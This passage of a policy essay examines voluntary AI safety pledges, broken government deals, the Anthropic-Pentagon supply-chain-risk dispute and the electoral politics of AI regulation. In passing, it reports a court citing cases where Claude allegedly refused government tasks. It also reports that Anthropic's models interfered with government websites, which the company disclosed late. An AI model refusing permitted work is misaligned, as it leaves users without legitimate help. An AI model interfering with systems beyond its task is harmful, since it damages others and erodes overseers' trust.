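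These scores measure what companies disclosed, not what they did. Only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. A company with excellent security could score zero because it had kept the details private, with good reason, since they might help a thief. In other places the scoring was generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

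The 64% figure for public reporting is therefore the best evidence of broken promises. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps sell them, but only five published safety evaluations. However, some companies may not have owed a report, because the July 2023 version covered only models beyond the industry frontier, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the company's own best.

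### The Seoul frameworks

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to assess the risks of their models before release and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If they could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, they would not develop or release it. They also promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025, explaining how they would do this. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the number later rose to 20.

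In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reported that eight of the 20 signatories had still not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories it names. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies* that helps to explain the number. Six companies, including France's Mistral, had published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was about AI that runs on devices.

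The existing frameworks are not very demanding. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve available in December 2025. The median score was about 18%, and a company that copied the best practice of every rival would have scored 54%. Wang and colleagues used a different scale, so these scores don't show that companies did worse on the Seoul commitments than on the White House ones. The paper also found that vague wording makes it hard to tell whether companies have kept their commitments.

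Eight companies broke their promise to publish, which was easy to check. The promise to hold back a dangerous model matters much more, but it is nearly impossible for outsiders to check because each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them.

### Britain's promise of early access

In November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that governments and leading developers would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), Politico reported the following April that three of four major developers had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute the early access they had agreed to. The AI Safety Newsletter, also citing Politico, named the three as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then its best model, without giving the institute any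 time to test it first.

According to Haven, Anthropic had let the institute test a model before release by June, so at least one of the three was late rather than simply unwilling. It is also unclear exactly what the companies had agreed to, because Sunak's sentence leaves out which models they meant, how long before release, and what kind of access.

Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry whether the voluntary commitments were enough, given the trouble over access, and when it would push for mandatory ones. The ministry responded by pointing to other pledges, the agreements reached in Seoul that day, which it said "speak for themselves" and called "a historic first".

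### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. It published a short report 22 days later and a more detailed 17-page one on 28 April. TIME reported that Google gave the model to the British institute (by then called the AI Security Institute) only after the release.

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, 2025). Signatories of those commitments had promised to "publicly report" what their models could do and how risky they were, and to disclose whether outsiders such as government institutes had taken part in testing. In April, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) had argued that Google was also breaking its 2023 pledge to the White House to publish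 reports on major new models.

Google replied that it was meeting all its public commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous checks. A Google executive had earlier said that the release was "experimental" and that a report would come with the full launch. The lawmakers' objection to that explanation was stronger, because Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Google had a better case on timing, since the lawmakers asked it to commit to a timetable for future reports, which suggests that the original promise didn't contain one.

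Other companies had worse records than Google. By late August, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". The head of PauseAI UK, the campaign group that released the letter, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London.

Under Rost's test, a company is accountable only if outsiders can see what it does and a competent body can make it justify its actions and impose consequences. The public eventually saw most of Google's test results, but Google explained itself to journalists by choice, and nobody had the power to penalise it.

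### The carmakers' promise

In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of its members' new cars from 185 grams per kilometre in 1995 to 140 by 2008. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised to reach the same level by 2009. They all made these promises to avoid threatened European legislation, according to IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005).

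The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community’s integrated approach* (2010) has the results:

| Carmakers | Target (g/km) | Deadline | Result (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| European | 140 | 2008 | 152.3 |
| Japanese | 140 | 2009 | 142.6 |
| Korean | 140 | 2009 | 141.8 |

The European companies delivered about 73% of the cut they had promised. The Japanese and Korean companies came very close to delivering all of theirs, but the recession helped them by changing what people bought in 2009.

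In February 2007, before the deadline, the Commission announced that it would propose a law. Progress had almost stopped, with European carmakers' average falling by only one gram between 2004 and 2006, to 159.7. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set a binding average of 130 grams, which carmakers had to reach in stages between 2012 and 2015, and a target of 95 from 2020. It applied to each manufacturer rather than to an association, and a manufacturer that exceeded its limit had to pay. A company could therefore no longer rely on its rivals to make the cuts, though manufacturers could choose to pool their averages.

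The missed pledge was probably an important cause of the law. The campaign group Transport & Environment goes further in *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), calling the recognition of that failure the inspiration for the binding targets. The regulation itself gives a slightly different reason, that the EU would miss its own longer-term goal of 120 grams without further measures. European leaders were also adopting much more ambitious climate targets in early 2007, so a law might have come even if the carmakers had been on course to meet their pledge.

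The case also shows how reluctant officials can be to admit that a deal is failing. A little over halfway through the agreement, Just Auto's *Cars won't make '08 CO2 goal* quoted an anonymous Commission source as saying it was "pretty common knowledge" inside the institution that European carmakers would miss the target, but "politically incorrect to say it". The Commission could not stay quiet for long, because the agreement set a numerical target and the Commission published progress data every year, a combination that none of the AI pledges had.

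The agreement was still a reasonable deal for the carmakers, because fourteen years passed between their promise and the first binding limit. This fits Glachant's account of companies that sign agreements to delay a law, although companies that wanted only delay would probably not have made nearly three-quarters of the promised cut.

### The disinformation code

The EU tried tighter voluntary terms against false information online before it turned to law. In 2018, Facebook, Google, Twitter and others agreed to a voluntary code of practice. According to *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024), reviewers found the code vague and incomplete, with no measurable objectives and no independent way to check platforms' claims. The Commission published guidance on how to fix it in 2021, and a much stronger version followed in 2022, with 44 commitments, 128 specific measures and a standard form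 for reporting on them.

Mündges and Park led a review of the first reports under the new code, 859 pages in total. The reviewers graded each response from 1 (poor) to 3 (good), and the average was 1.9. Google did best with 2.1. Twitter, which left many sections empty, got the lowest possible grade. The other platforms gave incomplete descriptions for about half of the measures and incomplete data for 58%.

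Twitter, now X, left the code in May 2023. The EU commissioner Thierry Breton replied that "obligations remain", as reported in DW's *EU* (2023). He was referring to the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks, including those to elections and public debate. It began to apply to them that August.

In February 2025 the Commission and national regulators agreed to tie the code to that law from July. All the major platforms except X took part (Kroet, 2025, *Online platforms disinformation code going formal, but X is out*). Joining is still optional, but a platform that stays out has to show that its own measures work at least as well as the code's. Independent auditors now check every year whether signatories keep their commitments.

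The platforms responded by promising less. Just before the change, the average service cut the number of measures it accepted from 77 to 53, out of 132, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*. Measures to support fact-checkers fell by 64%. TikTok said it would keep some of its fact-checking commitments only if similar services did the same, another example of the prisoner's dilemma. The EFCSN, a network of European fact-checkers, complains in *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) that some platforms were officially dropping commitments they had ignored for years.

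Fifty-three audited measures may well protect the public better than 77 unenforced ones. But the retreat is a warning for AI, where critics already accuse OpenAI of a similar one.

This case is weaker evidence than the carmakers' case that failed pledges lead to laws. The EU was working on the Digital Services Act anyway, and officials and platforms wrote the 2022 code to fit it. The first code's failures did lead to a much more specific second code, and the reports it required gave outsiders enough information to show that platforms were not complying.

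### How governments responded to the AI failures

| Pledge | Shortfall | What followed | Type of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access for the UK institute, 2023 | Three of four developers had reportedly not given it by April 2024 | The Seoul commitments in May 2024 | Another pledge |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Average score of 53% on public evidence | The White House accord of September 2026 | Another pledge |
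| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Eight of 20 companies without a proper framework | Laws in California and New York that make large developers publish frameworks and follow them | Legislation, by other governments |
| Google's Seoul promise to report on its models | Safety details more than a month late | Lawmakers' request for fixed deadlines and named testers | Tighter terms, but only as a request |

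Five of the six companies that signed the 2026 accord, all but xAI, had also signed in 2023. Their scores ranged from 50% for Nvidia to 83% for OpenAI. The accord adds outside audits but doesn't require companies to publish them, even though Wang and colleagues had recommended more than a year earlier that future commitments let the public verify what companies do. It is unclear whether the White House knew of this recommendation.

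American officials had tightened some terms before that. The Biden administration's testing agreements of August 2024 gave the government access to models, which the 2023 pledge had only implied. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that signed these agreements, were the only ones that demonstrably shared private information about risks with the government. In 2024 the administration also obtained pledges against using AI to make sexual images of people without their consent, in which Meta and Microsoft took on different duties suited to their businesses. These changes are some evidence that officials were learning, though that seems to have stopped when the administration left office.

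The state laws are loosely connected to the Seoul commitments. California was not a party to the commitments and had no duty to enforce them, but its legislature cited gaps in voluntary reporting as one reason for SB 53.

Britain came closest to legislating on the pledges it had collected itself, but Labour's promised bill has not appeared. The bill was meant to build on the commitments from the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, according to the UK government's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*. During the 2024 campaign, Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, had said he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests.

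### Why officials sign again

A government that accepts a second pledge may still have learned from the first. In the running example from the bargaining models, suppose the company offers a pledge of R = 3, which is worth 13.5 to the government if the company keeps it and nothing if the company breaks it. If signing means giving up on the law, the government compares 13.5q, where q is the chance that the company complies, with 18p, the expected value of holding out for a law. The last column of the table adds a political gain of 4 from signing itself.

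| Probability of a law (p) | Lowest q at which the government signs | Lowest q if the signing itself is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

Suppose a broken pledge lowers the government's estimate of q from 0.8 to 0.4. At p = 0.1 it still signs again, because an unreliable promise is better than a law that is very unlikely to pass. At p = 0.5 it would now refuse, unless it also values the signing itself. Officials can therefore correctly lower their trust in a company and still sign. A broken pledge should change their behaviour mainly when a law is a realistic alternative, as it was for the European Commission in 2007.

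This excuses the White House more than it excuses Britain, where Labour had the votes to pass a law. Other motives probably explain Britain's delay. GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer* quotes a technology executive who suspected in 2024 that ministers held back a bill because they "didn't want to upset their growth narrative". According to TIME, reports in February 2025 said Britain had delayed its plans in order to stay closer to the Trump administration's hands-off approach. Neither account suggests that ministers thought the voluntary commitments were working.

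In AI, officials may also never be sure that a pledge has failed. The carmakers could not dispute the figure of 152.3 grams, but Google could dispute whether a model available to hundreds of millions of people counted as launched, and OpenAI could dispute whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model. If trained researchers with a detailed rubric disagree on a quarter of the answers, a minister reluctant to accuse a large company of breaking its word can easily find a reason not to. If Hansen is right about planned failure, some governments may not have expected full compliance.

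The governments that obtain pledges are also seldom still in office to deal with the results. Biden's officials collected the 2023 commitments, but Trump's were in office when Google apparently broke one of them. Sunak announced the testing deal eight months before he lost power. A new government can treat an old pledge as its predecessor's problem. It has little reason to enforce the pledge and may know very little about how well the companies kept it.

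A new signing, by contrast, gives the government a ceremony and favourable headlines that day, while any failure takes months or years to emerge. The ministry that called the Seoul agreements "a historic first" could not yet have known whether anyone would keep them.

### What half-kept pledges may have achieved

A company that only partly keeps a promise may still do more than it would have without one. In AI, the best evidence for this is the spread of safety frameworks. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) reports that the Seoul commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. By the end of 2025 there were twelve such frameworks. Companies that had never written down how they would handle a catastrophic risk did so within about 18 months of promising to, and California could then make these frameworks binding.

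But the companies may have had other reasons. The EU's AI Act was coming into force over the same months, customers were asking about safety, and rivals were publishing frameworks. The White House scores may not show the pledge's effect either. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signatories scored well because the commitments suited the way they already did business, in which case their good behaviour was mostly not a result of the pledge.

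It is also unclear how much the carmakers' promise achieved. Transport & Environment attributes the fuel-saving models of 2008 to the coming law, record oil prices and new taxes on emissions, and doesn't mention the promise.

Critics of pledges argue that a government that refused the deal would have passed a law sooner, but this is also hard to prove. Without a pledge, the EU might have legislated on car emissions in 1998 or spent the next decade debating it.

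No study has measured either counterfactual well for AI. Wang and colleagues scored companies at a single date, so their results can't show whether any company changed. They recommend that companies report what they did differently because of a commitment. This would help, although companies have an obvious interest in reporting that they changed. Researchers could learn more by applying the same 30 questions to documents from before July 2023 and by scoring developers that did not sign, such as xAI. If the signatories improved no faster than the others, the defence of half-kept pledges would be much weaker.

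## Deals that governments broke and the risks of being seen to deal

Governments also break agreements. An administration can offer a developer a contract, lighter rules or a predictable path to release in return for safety measures, and then lose an election or change its mind. Economists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would gain if the government could make a firm promise, but nobody can hold it to one, so the developer agrees to less in return.

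This problem is worse for governments than for companies, because governments can change the rules that bind them. A new president can cancel a predecessor's executive order with a signature, and one legislature generally can't stop the next from passing a law.

### What an unreliable promise costs

In the running example, a company facing an even chance of a law (p = 0.5) accepts a deal of up to R = 4.2, because it believes the deal removes the threat. Suppose instead that the company has to do its part first, and that the government then keeps its promise not to legislate with probability r. If the government breaks the promise, the law has the same even chance as before, and the company would pay for it on top of what it has already spent. The company therefore accepts a deal only if:

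Cost of the deal ≤ r × p × cost of the law

| Chance that the government keeps its word (r) | Most the company accepts at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.75 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.25 | 2.1 |

The discount also hurts governments that mean to keep their word, because the company can't tell which governments those are. A minister a few months from an election may get no more than R = 3 when a minister secure in office could have got R = 4.2.

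When a deal involves testing, the developer probably fulfills its side first. If officials then abandon their promise of restraint, which they can do at any time, the developer can't take back what they learned from examining its unreleased model.

A government can make its promises more believable by letting someone else enforce them. California's agreement with OpenAI is fairly credible because a court settles disputes and neither side can end it alone. Clear public standards would help too. In August 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked the administration how it decides that a model is a national security risk, what legal authority it has for export-control orders on models, and which agencies decide. Answers would make a sudden change in policy easier to notice and challenge, though they wouldn't prevent one.

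### Mines, data centres and models

The economist Raymond Vernon described a version of this problem in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), his book on multinational companies. A government that wants a copper mine has to offer good terms, because the company can still dig somewhere else. Once the company has paid for the shaft and the railway, it can't move them, and the government can raise taxes or demand a share of the profits. Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain".

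Data centres resemble mines in that nobody can move the land, the building or the power connection, although an owner can ship the chips elsewhere. But a developer that rents its computing leaves much of the risk of a broken deal to the data centre's owner. The developer's most valuable assets are its staff, who can emigrate, and its models, which are computer files and easy to move. A model also loses value much faster than a copper deposit, and a government that drives a developer away loses access to next year's model. Each new model therefore renews the developer's bargaining power, as long as the company stays close to the leading developers.

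Vernon's idea therefore fits frontier developers poorly when the government is small. After Tumbler Ridge, Canada could not have threatened to seize much of OpenAI's property, and OpenAI could have tolerated the losses from leaving the country.

The fit is better for the United States because its government has leverage that doesn't depend on sunk investment. An American developer that moved its computing abroad would still want American customers and investors, and Washington controls exports of advanced chips. In June 2026, the administration used its power over who may have access to the technology to force Anthropic to disable its new models, without needing to seize a building. Sy and Hudgins called the step unprecedented.

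### The repeal of the 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents power over private industry. Companies training models above a computing threshold had to tell the government about their training, security measures, and safety test results. Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm backs AI start-ups, thought the threshold was too hard to enforce, according to Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in D.C.* (2024).

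President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the duty to report. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly but had not finished it. Biden's officials had also asked Congress to develop AI policies after the order. The Associated Press notes that Congress passed none, so Trump had no statute to repeal.

This relieved the companies of a burden, so it did not break a promise to them. But a developer that disliked the reports only had to wait 15 months, and one that had spent money preparing for a permanent system had wasted some of it. When a policy depends on one president, companies have good reason to do the minimum until the next election, which resembles the delaying strategy in Glachant's model.

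The White House commitments outlasted the order because only the companies had made promises, so Trump had nothing to revoke. The 2024 testing agreements also outlasted it, although he was not obliged to continue them.

A promise can stay on paper for years if no official checks whether it is kept, so its survival does not show that soft agreements last longer than legal duties. The testing agreements are better evidence of durability, because both sides kept using them. They gave the new administration something it wanted, but the reporting duty apparently did not.

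### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

The most serious breakdown in relations between a government and a frontier developer began with a contract that both sides liked. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the largely undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms for military users banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine would select and kill targets without human control. These bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way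 to enforce them and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new military platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The order made it harder to grant one supplier an exception.

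Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally uses for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He also raised the possibility of instead declaring the company essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and forcing it to supply Claude without limits.

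Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a phase-out of up to six months for some. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the negotiations, wrote in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

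In some respects this is Vernon's bargain. Anthropic had invested in clearances and in special models for national security users, and the Pentagon then reopened the terms. But the Pentagon's leverage came from the threat to Anthropic's business with other customers rather than from that investment, which was small for a company of Anthropic's size. More than a hundred businesses contacted the company in alarm, and Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone, many times the contract's value.

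The Pentagon had also come to depend on Claude. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon needed months to remove Claude and used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. The threat to compel supply makes little sense unless officials thought Claude would be hard to replace.

A company that cared only about money would probably have given in, unless it expected courts to block the penalties or expected to win customers by refusing. The government's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's valuation rose in the following months, but by then a court had suspended most of the measures.

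### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that in a democracy, elected officials and the law determine what the armed forces may do, and a supplier has no mandate to add its own limits. An army also has to know in advance that its tools will work. Thayer argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the California judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of critical technology keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael has said that Anthropic's leaders suggested the Pentagon could telephone them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits, an arrangement that military planners would not want to rely on.

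The Pentagon's concern about contractors also has some logic. In November 2026 Michael told CNBC that weapons developers make up much of the military's supply chain, so a model they can't use for weapons is a risk to that supply chain. He said Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management, which is broader than the two limits that Anthropic refused to drop, according to the court record.

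Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing laws. It said it had not sought a say over particular operations and had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company's strongest point is that the same limits were in force while the government vetted it and praised its work. It is hard to see why those limits would make Claude dangerous in March 2026 if they had not done so in July 2025.

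Both arguments depend on a gap in the law. Senator Elissa Slotkin said the dispute was happening because Congress had set no clear limits on AI in lethal weapons, according to Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026). Without those limits, the two sides had to settle the question by contract. A statute on autonomous weapons would have given "all lawful uses" a more definite meaning, and Anthropic might have been able to accept the phrase.

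The Pentagon was entitled to stop buying Claude, as Judge Lin agreed. It is harder to say whether it could also punish a supplier for refusing new terms.

### Two courts, two answers

The government had made its designation under two different laws, which put the dispute before two courts.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Early ruling | Suspended the measures on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
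| Final ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | It has no access to a model once the military has it | It trains the model and could in theory supply altered updates |
| Free speech | The government was punishing criticism | No violation |

Lin gave several reasons for thinking the government wanted to punish Anthropic. Officials had never mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The penalties came a day after Amodei's statement, and Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology in his announcement. She also found Michael's friendly email hard to reconcile with his description of Anthropic as hostile. The Pentagon may instead have been bargaining hard and using the designation to get a signature, which would explain the email better than either a real fear of sabotage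 or simple revenge. This is an inference, and it would not necessarily make the designation lawful.

The appeals court was much more willing to defer to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation, contrasting the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judges managing military technology during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September it held that the law in its case did not require the government to show malice. It also cited occasions when Claude had supposedly refused government tasks (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026), although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

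The courts ruled differently partly because the cases involved different statutes, but they also disagreed about whether the government had violated the Constitution. The government needed to win only one case, because either designation can keep Anthropic out of military contracts.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, but bases this on only three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favored the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's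 Case Next?*).

At the start of December 2026, the surviving designation was still in force. Contractors that used Claude in federal work faced legal risk, and Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

### Agreements that survived the quarrel

On 5 May 2026, two months after the designation, CAISI announced that it had renegotiated its testing agreement with Anthropic. The company was suing one part of the government while giving another part access to its models.

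Several things made this possible. The California court had suspended Trump's order to the agencies. CAISI was testing Claude, not buying it, so nobody had to settle the argument over military use. Above all, the government wanted something from Anthropic. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, helped reopen communication with the company because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was worried about what its Mythos model could do to the financial system. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April, and around then the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Mythos.

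Amodei signed the White House accord alongside Trump in September, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic. Trump had called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" in February.

This is strong evidence that one failed deal need not prevent others, at least for a company whose technology the government badly wants. A smaller developer without a model like Mythos might have been refused any other deal.

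The quarrel's effect on other companies is less clear. In court filings, trade associations described terminated contracts and said they feared their members could face the same treatment. Their fear is plausible, but they were arguing for one side. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all signed testing agreements that spring. These agreements give no sign that the designation made companies less willing to deal with the government. A penalty of this kind may well lead more companies to sign at first, because they fear the consequences of refusing, but later make them invest less in a partnership that officials can turn against them.

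### What officials risk by making a deal

Officials also worry about how a deal will make them look. The earlier example gave the signing itself a political value of 4 to the government. Suppose officials see a 20% chance of a scandal that would reduce that value by 25. The expected value of the signing is then −1, and at p = 0.5, before signing, the government has to be about 74% sure that the company will comply, up from 37%. Refusing a deal also carries a reputational risk, because officials would have to explain after an accident why they turned down the company's promises.

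Governments that make deals with AI developers risk looking captured by them. Horowitz described parts of Biden's order as "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", although the order imposed duties on the largest developers. The suspicion is hard to avoid when companies and safety advocates want the same rule. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about powerful open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies selling closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. An official who shares the worry for good reasons is therefore hard to tell from one the companies have won over.

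The opposite risk is looking hostile to innovation. Axios reported that the prevailing view in the White House in May 2026 was that light regulation would win the AI race, so an adviser who proposed compulsory testing was arguing against the president's message. Officials can also look hostile to a particular company. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael repeated on television that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk. The shares had already fallen on their first day, opening at $111.50 and closing at $97.17, and were at about $88 before the market opened on Friday. Steve Bannon, a Trump ally who wants stricter control of AI, complained about the timing and told the administration to "tighten up" its messages.

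### The director who lasted four days

The removal of Collin Burns from CAISI in April 2026 seems to be a case of reputational risk, but the evidence about motives is uneven. Burns had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that he was asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributes his departure after four days to his ties to the company.

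The official account mentions no such motive. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had chosen to go in a different direction. In this version, Burns was still completing the hiring formalities when the department picked Chris Fall instead.

The reported motive is more convincing than the official one, which explains very little, but it is ambiguous. Officials may have feared that a former employee of a developer would look too friendly to the industry he was supposed to test. Or they may have objected to Anthropic in particular, which the president had denounced weeks earlier. The reports mention only his work for Anthropic as the problem, not his time at OpenAI, which favours the second explanation. This is an inference, since no official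 has explained the decision on the record.

Either way, companies negotiating with CAISI had to deal with several leaders in a few months. Fall resigned within three months, and the head of CAISI's parent body took over as acting director. Still, CAISI announced its renewed agreement with Anthropic within weeks of Burns's removal. An official could apparently lose a job for having worked at Anthropic while the government was willing to keep testing Anthropic's models.

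### Embarrassed by a partner

An official who praises a company also takes on some of the risk of its next scandal. Amodei attended Trump's gathering in late September without mentioning that Anthropic's models had interfered with government websites. Anthropic told officials on 8 October and published a blog post the next evening, a Friday. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) quotes one official as saying, "They were hiding the ball." Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it had finished its reviews.

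Both accounts can be true. A company has good reason to investigate an incident before reporting it, and the White House can reasonably feel foolish when it has just staged a signing with that company. An agreed deadline for reporting incidents would have protected both sides, but the accord didn't include one.

Curi also found officials annoyed by Anthropic's draft for an AI safety bill. The draft included federal preemption, which the company had broadly opposed, and defined a catastrophe as an incident causing at least 50 deaths. A senior Anthropic policy official then withdrew parts of it. Anthropic said it opposes preemption unless strict federal rules come with it, and state laws, including California's, already use thresholds based on deaths, so the draft was less strange than the reaction suggests. But an official who had defended the first version would also have had to defend the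 retreat, which makes officials harder to win over next time.

Lawmakers from both parties told Curi that AI executives had become a political liability. Senator John Curtis, a Republican, said they were "tripping over their own shoelaces". Lawmakers often complained that chief executives alternate between promising prosperity and predicting disaster. Senator Bernie Moreno had written to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, attacked Trump for being close to technology billionaires.

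These interviews are good evidence that officials find the executives embarrassing, but much weaker evidence that embarrassment changes what governments agree to. Some sources were anonymous, and politicians who already disliked the companies' proposals had an obvious reason to complain about the executives. The White House still met all six signatories of the accord in December and got dates from them. If the October incident affected that relationship at all, it probably made officials ask for firmer terms, though growing public alarm about AI could have done the same.

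## How voters and campaign money affect willingness to negotiate

The lawmakers who call AI executives a political liability are thinking about voters. Electoral exposure is how much an official expects to gain or lose in votes or campaign money from a decision. It can change whether the official wants a deal with a developer and what terms they will accept. American officials had unusually strong reasons to think about this in 2026, because AI became a campaign issue and two rival groups with money from the AI industry spent a combined total of at least $117 million on the elections.

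### Blame, credit, jobs and money

Officials fear being blamed for a disaster. The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Among the ways to avoid blame, he listed keeping an issue off the agenda, passing the decision to somebody else, and waiting to see which side is popular before joining it. A pledge lets an official pass some of the blame to the companies, as in the part of Hansen's model that deals with criticism.

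Weaver's theory does not predict whether fear of blame leads to stricter rules. Voters can blame an official for an AI accident, but also for a factory or data centre that a company decides not to build. People who lose jobs know they have been harmed, but nobody can identify an accident that a rule prevented. Fear of blame therefore probably pushes officials towards weak rules until voters start to think a disaster is likely.

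Credit for visible action matters most just before an election, which favours pledges because officials can arrange one much faster than a law.

Jobs and investment give companies influence even if they never lobby. Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that officials know a fall in investment will cost them votes. This argument applies less well to AI when voters oppose the investment, because a company then has little leverage over a mayor when it threatens to build elsewhere. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults in late September 2026, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

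In Glachant's model, companies offer legislators campaign contributions in return for a weaker law. In the United States, however, some of the AI industry's campaign money supported stricter rules.

### Quiet politics

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) uses disputes over corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan to explain why public attention changes what companies can get. Managers generally got the rules they wanted when few voters were paying attention, because legislators and journalists deferred to their expertise. Once voters care about an issue, politicians have a reason to overrule managers, and lobbying becomes less effective.

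Testing agreements are a good example of quiet politics. Few voters have heard of CAISI, and the White House has kept its testing framework secret. The September 2026 accord drew much more public attention.

Even when voters pay attention to AI, companies may still have a lot of influence over the details of laws. Voters can tell whether their governor signed an AI safety law, but few will check whether a loss of control has to injure someone before a company must report it. California's and New York's laws both became weaker in ways that were hard to notice from the headlines.

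### Three predictions

In the running example, an election can produce opposite results. The company again offers a pledge of R = 3, worth 13.5 to the government if the company keeps it. If the government thinks there is a 60% chance of that, the pledge is worth 8.1. Signing also has a political value, which can be negative, but the government must give up on a law worth 18 to sign.

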